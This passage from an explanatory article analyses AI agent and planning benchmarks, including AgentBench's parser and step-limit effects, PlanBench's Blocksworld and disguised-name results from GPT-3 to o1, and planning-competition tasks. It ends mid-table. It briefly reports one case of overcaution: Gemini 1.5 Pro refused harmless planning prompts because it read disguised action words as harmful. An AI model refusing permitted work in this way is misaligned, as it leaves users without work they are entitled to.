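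Liu and colleagues also print both models' attempts at one household task, putting a clean bar of soap on the countertop. GPT-4 searched four cabinets, two sinks and the toilet, then wrongly stated that there was no soap in the room. This wasn't a permitted action, so the environment returned a message that nothing had happened. GPT-4 then checked the countertop, found the soap there, washed it and put it back.

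GPT-3.5 opened the first cabinet, found a cloth and closed it again. It then tried to examine the second cabinet without walking to it, and the environment described the first cabinet again. GPT-3.5 apologised, reopened the first cabinet, found the same cloth and repeated this loop several times. The scaffold parsed its commands correctly, but the model failed to work out why it was still looking at the first cabinet, which is a planning failure. This is only one example, which the researchers chose to illustrate the difference, but it fits the calculation above.

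### What a format failure measures

Liu and colleagues attribute most invalid formats and actions to poor instruction following. On this view, the failures belong in the score, because an agent has to communicate with other software, and a model that ignores explicit format instructions will be unreliable in many products.

But they also suggest another cause. The database environment required a layout close but not identical to one that some models had probably seen in training, and the models may have reverted to the familiar one. If so, the score partly measures how well a model's training happens to match one parser.

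One of GPT-4's failures shows how hard it is to separate being unable to solve a task from failing to give the answer in a usable form. In a database task, it had to change the capacity of a sports team in a table. It explained how SQL's UPDATE statement works, gave a template with placeholder names, correctly listed the values to fill in, and ended by proposing to run the operation. A more tolerant parser wouldn't have helped, because the reply never included the finished statement, but a second try might well have, since GPT-4 had already worked out everything the statement needed.

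In web browsing, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 scored 25.0 and its successor, Claude 2, scored 0.0, although Claude 2 did better in six of the other seven environments. A mismatch between Claude 2's replies and the scaffold is a more likely explanation than a complete loss of ability. Invalid actions ended 8.4% of all web browsing runs, which is consistent with a mismatch, since one model out of 27 failing that way every time would account for only about 3.7%. If Claude 2 had matched Claude 1.3 in web browsing, its overall score would have been 2.76 instead of 2.49, and its lead over Claude 1.3 would have been 0.32 instead of 0.05.

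### Changing the interface

The cleanest way to measure the effect of format is to grade the same replies twice, as Chen and colleagues did with and without the code fences. For AgentBench, this would mean saving the replies and reading them again with a more tolerant parser. A separate test could give every model a second try.

The closest thing to such a test on AgentBench changes more than the format. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, on six of the environments. They kept the original tasks and rules for success but replaced the scaffold with their own. In the new scaffold, the model acts through structured tool calls, which name a tool and its inputs in a fixed, machine-readable form.

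| Environment | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, new scaffold | Llama-2-70B, original | Llama-2-70B, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 36.7 | 63.3 | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| Knowledge graph | 25.9 | 58.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 33.7 | 26.9 | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| Puzzles | 10.5 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Web shopping | 64.1 | 56.5 | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| Web browsing | 20.0 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 |

Zhu and colleagues judge from the run records that GPT-3.5 gained 26.6 points on databases largely because fewer replies failed to parse. This supports the view that the original database score partly measured how well replies fit the parser. The 32-point gain on the knowledge graph must have another cause, because the original runs there had no invalid formats. The new scaffold also has different instructions and error handling, and it allows 20 steps instead of 15. The GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot may also have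 been different.

Under AgentBench's weights, these six results would raise GPT-3.5's overall score from 2.32 to about 2.92 if its operating-system and household scores stayed the same. That would close about a third of the gap to GPT-4's original score. But Zhu and colleagues didn't rerun GPT-4 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 might have gained as much or more.

Structured calls also affect scores unevenly. With them, Llama-2-70B gained over 40 points on databases and in web shopping but fell almost to zero in the card game and to zero in web browsing. Zhu and colleagues note that older models not trained in tool calls must produce the structure from instructions alone and are more likely to get it wrong.

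A change of scaffold can also put an older model ahead of a newer one. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 20.0% in the original scaffold. In the new scaffold, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 55.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 wrote short calls that the software could run directly, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed the calls or broke the format. They based this explanation on reading a selection of runs and didn't test it by changing only the format.

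Parsing failures can also make a model look safer than it is. On Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how often an agent avoids unsafe behaviour, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 31.2% to 21.0% in the new scaffold, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. Zhu and colleagues think the old scaffold failed to carry out some of the unsafe actions.

### Format failures in newer models

Zhu and colleagues also tested four models from 2025 in the same scaffold. On AgentBench's database tasks, three of them scored between 71% and 75%, ahead of GPT-3.5's 63.3%, but Qwen3-235B scored only 53.7%. In web shopping, GPT-3.5 scored 56.5%, higher than all four, which ranged from 32.0% to 52.0%. Even with the old text format removed, these scores are hard to take as a ranking of general capability.

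A language model then labelled the causes of the four models' failures across the study's benchmarks. A failed run could receive several labels, so the figures are shares of labels and not of runs:

| Model | Faulty reasoning | Unreadable output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71.6% | not stated |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.2% | not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | 37.8% |

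Calls to nonexistent tools or with invalid inputs made up another 12.9% of the labels for GPT-5 mini and 13.6% for Qwen3-235B. Format failures therefore still occurred two years after AgentBench, but for three of the four models they were less common than reasoning mistakes.

AgentBench classifies each run only by how it ends, so a run in which the model makes three malformed moves and then recovers counts as completed. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks in seven languages, records malformed actions per task separately from whether the run succeeds, fails to execute an action or hits the step limit. A tester can then see whether a new version makes fewer format errors or is just better at recovering from them.

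### Step limits

On AgentBench's knowledge graph and puzzle tasks, runs most often ended because the model ran out of turns. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of weak reasoning over many turns. That is fair for GPT-3.5 in the soap task, because it would have kept opening the same cabinet however many turns it had. But a model making slow progress can also run out of turns, and a higher limit might let it finish.

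Agents still often reached step limits in 2026. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in 20 web applications, with a limit of 50 browser actions per task. Eight models ran in GenericAgent, a simple ReAct scaffold. The study reports 1,683 failed runs for these models, of which 878 (52.2%) reached the limit. However, its success rates imply about 1,900 failures, which would put the share closer to 46%.

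The limit was much less important for agents built on programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which reached it in only 92 of 633 failed runs, or 14.5%. The share also varied within this group:

| Agent | Success rate | Share of failures that reached 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 3.5% |
| Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 8.0% |
| OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 20.3% |
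| OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 3.8% |
| OpenCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 32.1% |

These shares limit how much a higher cap could change the ranking. Claude Code reached the cap in about 4 of its 300 runs, so more steps could raise its success rate by little more than 1 point. OpenCode with Kimi reached it in about 24 runs and could gain up to 8 points, enough to move it from third place to first. OpenCode with Gemini could gain up to about 17 points and also overtake the two leaders, but only if nearly all of its capped runs would have succeeded with more steps.

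Two of the failures show why this is an upper bound. OpenCode with Kimi had collected the details for a sales order from two applications and entered them in a third, but it reached step 50 before saving the order. A few more steps would probably have been enough. GenericAgent with Gemini 3.1 Pro had to summarise a support ticket on a new page in another application. It spent all 50 steps in the ticketing application, so there is little reason to think that 10 more would have helped.

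## PlanBench from GPT-3 to o1

An AgentBench run could fail because of a bad plan, but also because of a step limit, a forbidden action or an unreadable reply. PlanBench, a benchmark from Arizona State University, removes some of these other causes of failure. The model reads a planning problem and writes the whole plan in one reply, and a program checks whether the plan works. On the benchmark's main set of 600 problems, GPT-3 scored 1%. In September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 97.8%.

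### Blocksworld and its rules

The 600 problems come from Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and a hand moves them one at a time. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, give an example with three blocks. Block A stands on block B, and block C stands next to them on the table. The goal is a single stack with B at the bottom, C in the middle and A on top. Six actions are enough:

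1. Unstack A from B.
2. Put A down on the table.
3. Pick up C.
4. Stack C on B.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on C.

The order matters. Moving A straight onto C would achieve half of the goal in two actions, but C couldn't move onto B with A on top of it, so the planner would have to take A off again.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One PDDL file describes the possible facts and actions, and another lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Blocksworld has four actions:

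| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |

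If s is the set of facts that hold now, action a is possible only when all its preconditions are in s, and it leads to the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action makes false and true. A plan is correct if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal. A program called VAL checks this mechanically. It accepts any correct plan, including one that is longer than necessary.

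A classical planner is a program that finds such plans by searching the states that the actions can reach. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in an average of 0.265 seconds each. Solving Blocksworld doesn't require a language model, but its exact rules make it a good test for one.

### The 600 problems and their disguises

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) has eight kinds of test, such as writing a plan, checking a given plan and replanning after an unexpected change. Most later comparisons use only the plan-writing test. The 600 problems have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 actions to solve. The prompt explains the rules in English and may include one solved example. The benchmark's software reads one action per line, translates each line into PDDL with templates and passes the result to VAL. If it can't extract a plan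 from the reply, the attempt counts as wrong.

Mystery Blocksworld contains the same 600 problems with misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block that stands on another "craves" it. A second version uses random strings of letters and digits. Neither disguise affects a classical planner. The planning researcher Drew McDermott introduced the idea of disguising a domain at the 1998 International Planning Competition, to check that the competing programs didn't depend on a particular one. A language model that works from the rules in the prompt should handle the new names, while one that relies on training text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

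### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran OpenAI's models up to GPT-4 on both versions:

| Model | Plain, one example | Plain, no example | Mystery, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | not tested | 0.0% |
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8% | not tested | 2.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 4.3% |

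GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on the plain problems is about 13 standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. GPT-4 still did much worse than people. Of 50 participants given one plain problem each, 39 (78%) found a correct plan.

GPT-4's score also depended on the language of the prompt. It fell to 12.5% with an example and 17.7% without one when the rules and problems were in PDDL instead of English. In English, adding written reasoning for each step of the example hardly helped (35.7%). *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) tested such prompts more thoroughly on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They helped only on very narrow sets of problems and stopped working beyond a handful of blocks, so asking an ordinary model to reason at greater length was not enough to make it plan reliably.

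Extra training had a larger effect. After fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems, GPT-3 solved 20% of the test set. Valmeekam and colleagues call this a limited improvement, but it is twenty times the original score. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind later fine-tuned a small Gemini model on optimal plans from Fast Downward, and it scored 96% on new problems with three to seven blocks. A language model can evidently learn plain Blocksworld without long hidden reasoning, so a model's low score partly reflects what its developers chose to train it on.

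### One example or none

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the group published results for newer models on the same 600 problems, with and without a solved example:

| Model | One example | No example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 (34.3%) | 210 (35.0%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 (23.0%) | 241 (40.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 170 (28.3%) | 213 (35.5%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 (48.2%) | 356 (59.3%) |
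| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 (57.7%) | 329 (54.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 (47.3%) | 376 (62.7%) |

The paper prints slightly lower percentages for some of these counts, such as 34.6% for GPT-4's 210 successes.

GPT-4 beats its successor GPT-4 Turbo by 11 points when given one example, but trails it by 5 when given none. The 11-point gap is more than four standard errors. The 5-point gap is 1.9 standard errors if the two scores are independent, and probably about 2.6 if one compares the models problem by problem. GPT-4o is 6 points behind GPT-4 with an example and level with it without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus also change places, with Sonnet ahead by 9.5 points in one setting and behind by 4.5 in the other.

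If capability means success under some reasonable prompt, each model should be judged by the better of its two scores. By that measure, GPT-4 Turbo beats GPT-4 by 5 points, and GPT-4o beats GPT-4 by less than 1. A tester who used only the one-example prompt would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at planning.

The evaluation shows that an example often lowers accuracy, but not why. A model may copy the example's plan too closely. The group had earlier found a hint of this in InstructGPT-3, whose accuracy dropped when they replaced the example in the prompts for problems it had solved. The drop is limited evidence of copying, though, because the test included only solved problems, so any change in the replies, even a random one, could only lower the score.

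A model's score can also depend on how many solved examples the prompt contains. Bohnet and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo up to 200 examples in the prompt and tested it on their own problems, which had three to seven blocks. It scored close to zero with one example and 43% with 200. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 35% on these problems with one example, far higher than GPT-4 Turbo, although it scores lower than GPT-4 Turbo on PlanBench with either prompt.

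With disguised names, the choice of prompt hardly mattered because every model failed almost every problem. The best score was GPT-4's 4.3%, and when the prompt contained no example, no model solved more than 5 of the 600 problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, apparently because it took prompts full of words like "attack" and "pain" for something harmful. It therefore has no score, and the refusal isn't evidence of how well it can plan.

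### The jump to o1-preview

The same 2024 evaluation tested o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini within a week of their release. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable weights, came out a few months later, and the group added it to *LLMs and Planning*, its public leaderboard. None of these results used a solved example:

| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview | o1-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
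|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 plain | 62.7% | 97.8% | 56.7% | 99.1% |
| 600 Mystery | 0.8% | 52.8% | 19.2% | 43.3% |
| 600 with random names | 0.0% | 37.3% | 3.5% | 25.8% |
| 110 longer | not reported | 23.6% | 10.0% | 53.6% |

On plain Blocksworld, o1-mini did worse than Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary model. On Mystery, which disguises the problems with unfamiliar names, o1-mini solved 115 problems and Llama solved 5. The disguised problems matter because they show the effect of whatever OpenAI changed much more clearly than the plain ones do.

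The random names were added because the Mystery problems had been public since 2022, and o1-preview might have seen them in training. With the new names, its score fell by another 15 points, which could reflect lost familiarity or the difficulty of keeping track of long random strings. But it still solved 224 problems with previously unpublished names, so exposure to the old wording can't account for most of the improvement. The models were also still sensitive to prompts. On Mystery, including a solved example lowered o1-preview's score from 52.8% to about 41%.

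### A more forgiving reader

The comparison wasn't entirely even. Earlier models had to write their plans in the required format themselves, but o1-preview didn't always follow formatting instructions, so the evaluation used GPT-4o-mini to translate its replies into PDDL and then a small program to remove stray symbols. The evaluation doesn't report what the older models would have scored with the same help.

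For GPT-4, the group's 2023 study gives an upper limit on how much this could have helped. The researchers rechecked GPT-4's plans under relaxed rules, ignoring all preconditions and everything that an action makes false, and about 39% of the plans still didn't reach the goal. A plan that the software couldn't read would also fail this check, so at most 39% of the plans were unreadable. Even if all of these were unreadable but otherwise correct, GPT-4 would have scored about 73%, still 25 points below o1-preview. The real effect was probably far smaller, since the researchers describe these plans as missing the goal.

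No such check exists for GPT-4o, but it would match o1-preview only if 374 of its 387 failures on the plain problems were correct plans in the wrong format. GPT-4o-mini is also unlikely to have repaired bad plans while translating them, since on its own it solved only 9% of the plain problems and none of the Mystery ones. The extraction method may have widened the gap on plain Blocksworld somewhat, but it can't have produced most of it. On Mystery it matters even less, because the older models failed there even when a solved example showed them the format.

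### Longer problems

The 110 longer problems have between 6 and 20 blocks and need 20 to 40 actions. o1-preview solved 26 of them, mostly ones that need fewer than 28 actions. Part of its fall from 97.8% on the plain problems to 23.6% on the longer ones may come from the switch from English to PDDL prompts. That switch alone had cut GPT-4's score by at least half. But accuracy also fell with length within the 110 problems, which were all in PDDL, so length had an effect of its own.

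A limit on reasoning may also have lowered o1-preview's score. The number of reasoning tokens it generated levelled off on harder problems, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped it in this early version. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, the journal version of the o1 study, that o1 does even better within a larger system that adds computing power. The 23.6% measures a single attempt and may therefore understate what o1-preview could do in a good scaffold.

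### What the plans cost

OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens although users can't see them, so o1-preview was far more expensive than its predecessors. Dividing the price of 100 problems by the number solved gives the cost of a correct plan:

| Model | Price per 100 plain problems | Solved, no example | Price per correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | $42.12 | 97.8% | 43 cents |
| o1-mini | $3.69 | 56.7% | 6.5 cents |
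| GPT-4 | $1.80 | 35.0% | 5.1 cents |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $1.20 | 40.2% | 3.0 cents |
| GPT-4o | $0.65 | 35.5% | 1.8 cents |

By this measure, a correct plan from o1-preview costs about 8 times as much as one from GPT-4 and 23 times as much as one from GPT-4o. But the lower cost applies only to problems that the cheaper model can solve, and without a checker the user doesn't know which plans are correct.

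It is fairer to compare one attempt by o1-preview with repeated attempts by a cheaper model at the same total cost, using VAL to pick out a correct plan. One o1-preview attempt costs as much as 23 attempts by GPT-4 or 64 by GPT-4o. If each GPT-4 attempt independently had a 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99.9% of the problems (1 − 0.6¹⁵).

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) ran this experiment with GPT-4. It solved 40% of its Blocksworld problems in one attempt, 68% within 15 and 72% within 25. The reason for the shortfall is that the chance of success differs from problem to problem. If it is pᵢ on problem i, the expected share solved within k attempts is the average of

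1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

over all problems. In an extreme case, a model always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, and then more attempts achieve nothing. GPT-4 was somewhere in between. A failed attempt is a sign that the problem is hard for the model, so the next attempt is also likely to fail.

GPT-4 costs $1.80 per 100 attempts, so 25 attempts at each of 100 problems cost at most $45, about the same as o1-preview. GPT-4 solves 72% of the problems this way, compared with 97.8% for o1-preview. Stopping at the first correct plan reduces GPT-4's cost to roughly $15 to $23.

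GPT-4 does better when it also receives the checker's error messages. In the 2023 study, researchers gave GPT-4 VAL's error messages on 50 plain problems it had failed, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of them, after 3.7 rounds on average. The o1 paper cites this as 82% accuracy on a subset of the test set, which understates the result because the subset contained only problems GPT-4 had failed. If the 50 were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with feedback would solve 34% of all the problems on the first attempt and 82% of the rest, about 88% in total. At about five calls per problem, this would cost around $9 per 100 problems if every call had the same price, and somewhat more in practice because later prompts are longer.

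This works only if the checker is reliable. GPT-4 reached only 55% when it judged its own plans. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports the same figure and notes that even this gain might come from the extra attempts rather than the criticism.

On Mystery, repeated attempts do far less:

| Method | Plain | Mystery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 1 attempt | 40% | 4% |
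| GPT-4, up to 25 attempts with a checker | 72% | 14% |
| GPT-4, up to 15 rounds of feedback (estimate) | 88% | 14% |
| o1-preview, 1 attempt | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The estimates in the third row combine GPT-4's first-attempt scores with its later results on 50 problems of each kind that it had failed the first time. It solved 5 of the 50 Mystery problems. Because the sample is small, its true total on Mystery problems could be as high as 25%, which is less than half of o1-preview's score.

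In the journal version of the o1 study, Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that at o1's prices, other ways of using computing power "can do just as well". GPT-4's results nearly support this on plain Blocksworld, where most of o1-preview's 63-point lead disappears once GPT-4 has a checker and a similar budget. On Mystery, o1-preview keeps a lead of almost 40 points even though GPT-4 has help from VAL and o1-preview has none. That lead is also the hardest to explain by the answer format or memorised problems, so it is the best evidence of a real gain in capability.

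### Retrieval or reasoning?

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati interpret the results as a change in kind. In their view, ordinary language models do "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles plans they have seen. They suggest that o1 does approximate reasoning. They guess that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to teach it which reasoning steps are useful. They acknowledge that this is speculation, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed how o1 works.

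Their main evidence is the collapse of the older models' scores on Mystery, since renaming leaves the logic unchanged. One can object that renaming makes a problem harder for anyone who reads it as language. The usual meaning of "attack" interferes, and a reader has to keep looking up what the action does in the problem. The human participants, who scored 78%, saw only the plain version, so their result doesn't show how much harder renaming would make the problem for people.

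Valmeekam and colleagues partly answered this by giving GPT-4 a complete glossary that explained each disguised term as a statement about blocks. If GPT-4 could combine translation with planning, it should have come close to the 35% it scored on the undisguised problems, but it reached only 10%. It still had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back in one reply, so the result shows that it couldn't combine these steps reliably, but not which of them failed.

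A second objection is that o1-preview also fails the test. Its score falls from 97.8% to 37.3% when the names are random. If a fall after renaming is a sign of retrieval, then o1-preview also retrieves to a considerable extent, and the two kinds of model differ only in degree.

On Mystery, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens for problems with longer plans, as expected if it works through the steps. On plain Blocksworld, the number of tokens didn't correlate with the number of states a search would have to examine. Like people solving block puzzles, the model evidently wasn't doing a systematic search of the kind Fast Downward runs.

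o1-preview was also weak at recognising impossible problems. The researchers changed 100 plain problems so that no plan could reach the goal, for example by requiring two blocks to stand on each other. o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. For the other 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, which counted as wrong. A more lenient grader might have accepted those too, raising its score to 46. With random names it recognised only 16%, and it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models almost never called a problem impossible, whether it was or not.

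These failures are good reasons not to trust an unchecked plan from o1-preview. The comparison with GPT-4 still holds, because it depends only on o1-preview being able to apply unfamiliar rules from a prompt much more often. The first half of the paper's title, that language models still can't plan, was about the ordinary models of 2024. The reasoning models that Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* have since done better on harder problems.

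## Planning-competition tasks from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The best reasoning models solve nearly all of PlanBench's plain Blocksworld problems, so those problems barely distinguish strong models. Corrêa and colleagues set much larger tasks, with up to 477 blocks instead of five. Their study, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, covers eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. It has 45 tasks per domain, 360 in all.

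The tasks were newly generated within the competition's size ranges, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the domain and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL, the plan checker that PlanBench also uses, checked whether each plan worked. The temperature was 0.1 for every model except GPT-5, which accepts only 1.0, and the output limits were the providers' defaults. In a second version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names.

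| Model or planner | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

On the standard tasks, GPT-5 leads GPT-4.1 by about 18 standard errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5 by about 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the best classical planner by 11 tasks, which is less than one standard error if the two results are independent, so this difference is too small to establish that Gemini is better.

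### Equal totals from different domains

The November version of the study used a single classical planner, LAMA, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task and stopped at its first plan. LAMA solved 204 standard tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, but mostly in different domains:

| Domain | What to plan | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
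| Blocksworld | restacking blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack | sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile | robots painting a floor pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | an elevator carrying passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers | planetary rovers collecting samples | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | pushing boxes onto targets | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
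| Spanner | collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | vehicles delivering packages | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

GPT-5 leads LAMA by 50 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner combined. In the other six domains, one of which is tied, LAMA leads by 171 tasks to 122. Spanner tasks of any size can be solved by picking up every spanner on the way to the nuts, and GPT-5 solved all 45 of them. LAMA, which searches each task from scratch, solved 15. A different choice of eight domains could easily have given either one a clear lead.

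The count also doesn't measure plan quality, since any valid plan earns full credit, whatever its length. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) accepts such counts as proof that language models can plan, but objects that they don't show how the models reason or how close their plans come to the shortest possible.

### What the disguise rules out

GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with the original names and none after the names changed. It evidently relied on words such as "stack" or "board" and could not work from the rules alone. The number of tasks solved fell from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 (26%), from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek R1 (41%), and from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (6%). These are net losses, because a model can fail some tasks with the original names and solve them with the new ones.

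GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have succeeded on the disguised tasks by repeating remembered solutions, because the tasks were new and the names in them were random. Unlike GPT-4.1, they also can't have depended on the everyday meaning of the names.

A third explanation, that the model recognises the disguised domains, can be only partly ruled out. A reader who knows Blocksworld can recognise it under any names from its four actions and how their preconditions fit together. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight disguised domains. Recognising a domain can suggest a strategy, though not a plan for a new task. In Blocksworld, for example, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. The model still has to carry this out without a mistake on many randomly named blocks.

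Even if Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 180 tasks in the four domains it recognised, its total means it must have solved at least 51 of the 180 tasks in the four it did not recognise. GPT-4.1 solved none of the tasks in those four. It is harder to say how much recognition helped. A stricter test would use newly invented domains, for which no published strategy exists.

Replacing the normal names with random ones also shrinks GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 tasks to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in four domains when the names were random. With 45 tasks per domain and one attempt at each task, each of these gains could be due to chance. But the model also generated substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks it solved, and the extra reasoning may have made up for some of the lost meaning.

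### Why zero can't rank weak models

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, but some were impossible for it regardless of its planning ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page, the model can handle 16,385 tokens in total and write at most 4,096. The study's appendices give task sizes and plan lengths but no token counts, so readers can only estimate whether the tasks fit within those limits.

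LAMA's longest plan, for an elevator task, has 1,438 actions. An action with its name, two objects and brackets takes about eight tokens, so GPT-3.5 would use up 4,096 tokens after about 500 actions. LAMA's longest plans in Blocksworld, Rovers and Sokoban, which have between 860 and 1,194 actions, would not fit either. Some task descriptions are also too long. A Floortile task lists which tiles lie above, below, left and right of each other, which comes to about 3,500 facts for the largest floor, with 899 tiles. Even at five tokens each, these facts would overflow GPT-3.5's context window.

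However, GPT-3.5 also failed the smallest tasks, which fit easily, including an elevator task with a single passenger and a Blocksworld task with five blocks. Some of these failures may have been formatting errors, since the prompt required an exact layout and the study doesn't count unreadable replies separately.

A benchmark has a floor effect when its tasks are so hard that weak models all score at or near zero, even if they differ in ability. On the disguised tasks, for example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 both score zero, although GPT-4.1 solves 20 of the standard tasks. Anyone who saw only the disguised results would conclude that OpenAI's models made no progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and then improved suddenly with GPT-5. GPT-4 solved several times as many of PlanBench's easier problems as GPT-3.5 did, a difference that a harder test might not have shown.

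Long plans make this worse, because a single wrong action ruins the whole plan. Suppose a model gets each action right with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of writing a correct plan with L actions is then

q^L

For a plan with 100 actions, the results are:

| Chance of getting each action right | Chance of a correct plan |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
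| 99.9% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% would be a large improvement, but a model would probably score zero on 45 such tasks at either rate. Cutting it further to 1% would raise the score to more than a third. Real errors aren't independent, and a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake while reasoning. Still, steady progress on single steps can look like a sudden jump in solved tasks, which may explain some of the rise from 20 to 205.

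### What changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in its limits on text, in the tokens it spends before answering, and in its training.

The limits can explain little of the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists a context window of 1,047,576 tokens, more than twice the 400,000 on its *GPT-5* page. GPT-4.1 can write 32,768 tokens in one reply, which allows more than 22 tokens for each of the 1,438 actions in LAMA's longest plan. GPT-5 can write 128,000 tokens, including its reasoning, but it seems to have used fewer on most tasks. Its runs cost about $100, which buys at most 10 million output tokens at $10 per million. That is an average of no more than 28,000 tokens for each of 360 tasks, or half as many if the bill covered both versions. An average GPT-5 reply would therefore have fitted within GPT-4.1's output limit, although the longest ones might not have.

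The tokens spent on reasoning are a much stronger candidate explanation for the difference in score. GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning step, and the prompt for every model included the instruction "provide only the plan". GPT-4.1 therefore had to start writing a plan with hundreds of steps without writing out any reasoning first, while GPT-5 could reason at length before it answered. The fairest comparison would let GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning first and would also run GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning effort.

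Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, ran GPT-5 at several effort settings on its general index of knowledge, mathematics and programming. GPT-5 scored 68 at high effort and 44 at minimal effort, which is close to GPT-4.1's score. It used 23 times as many tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest.

A planning task gives a sharper contrast. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path, without tools. The two OpenAI models solved the following numbers of 100 mazes:

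| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 15 |
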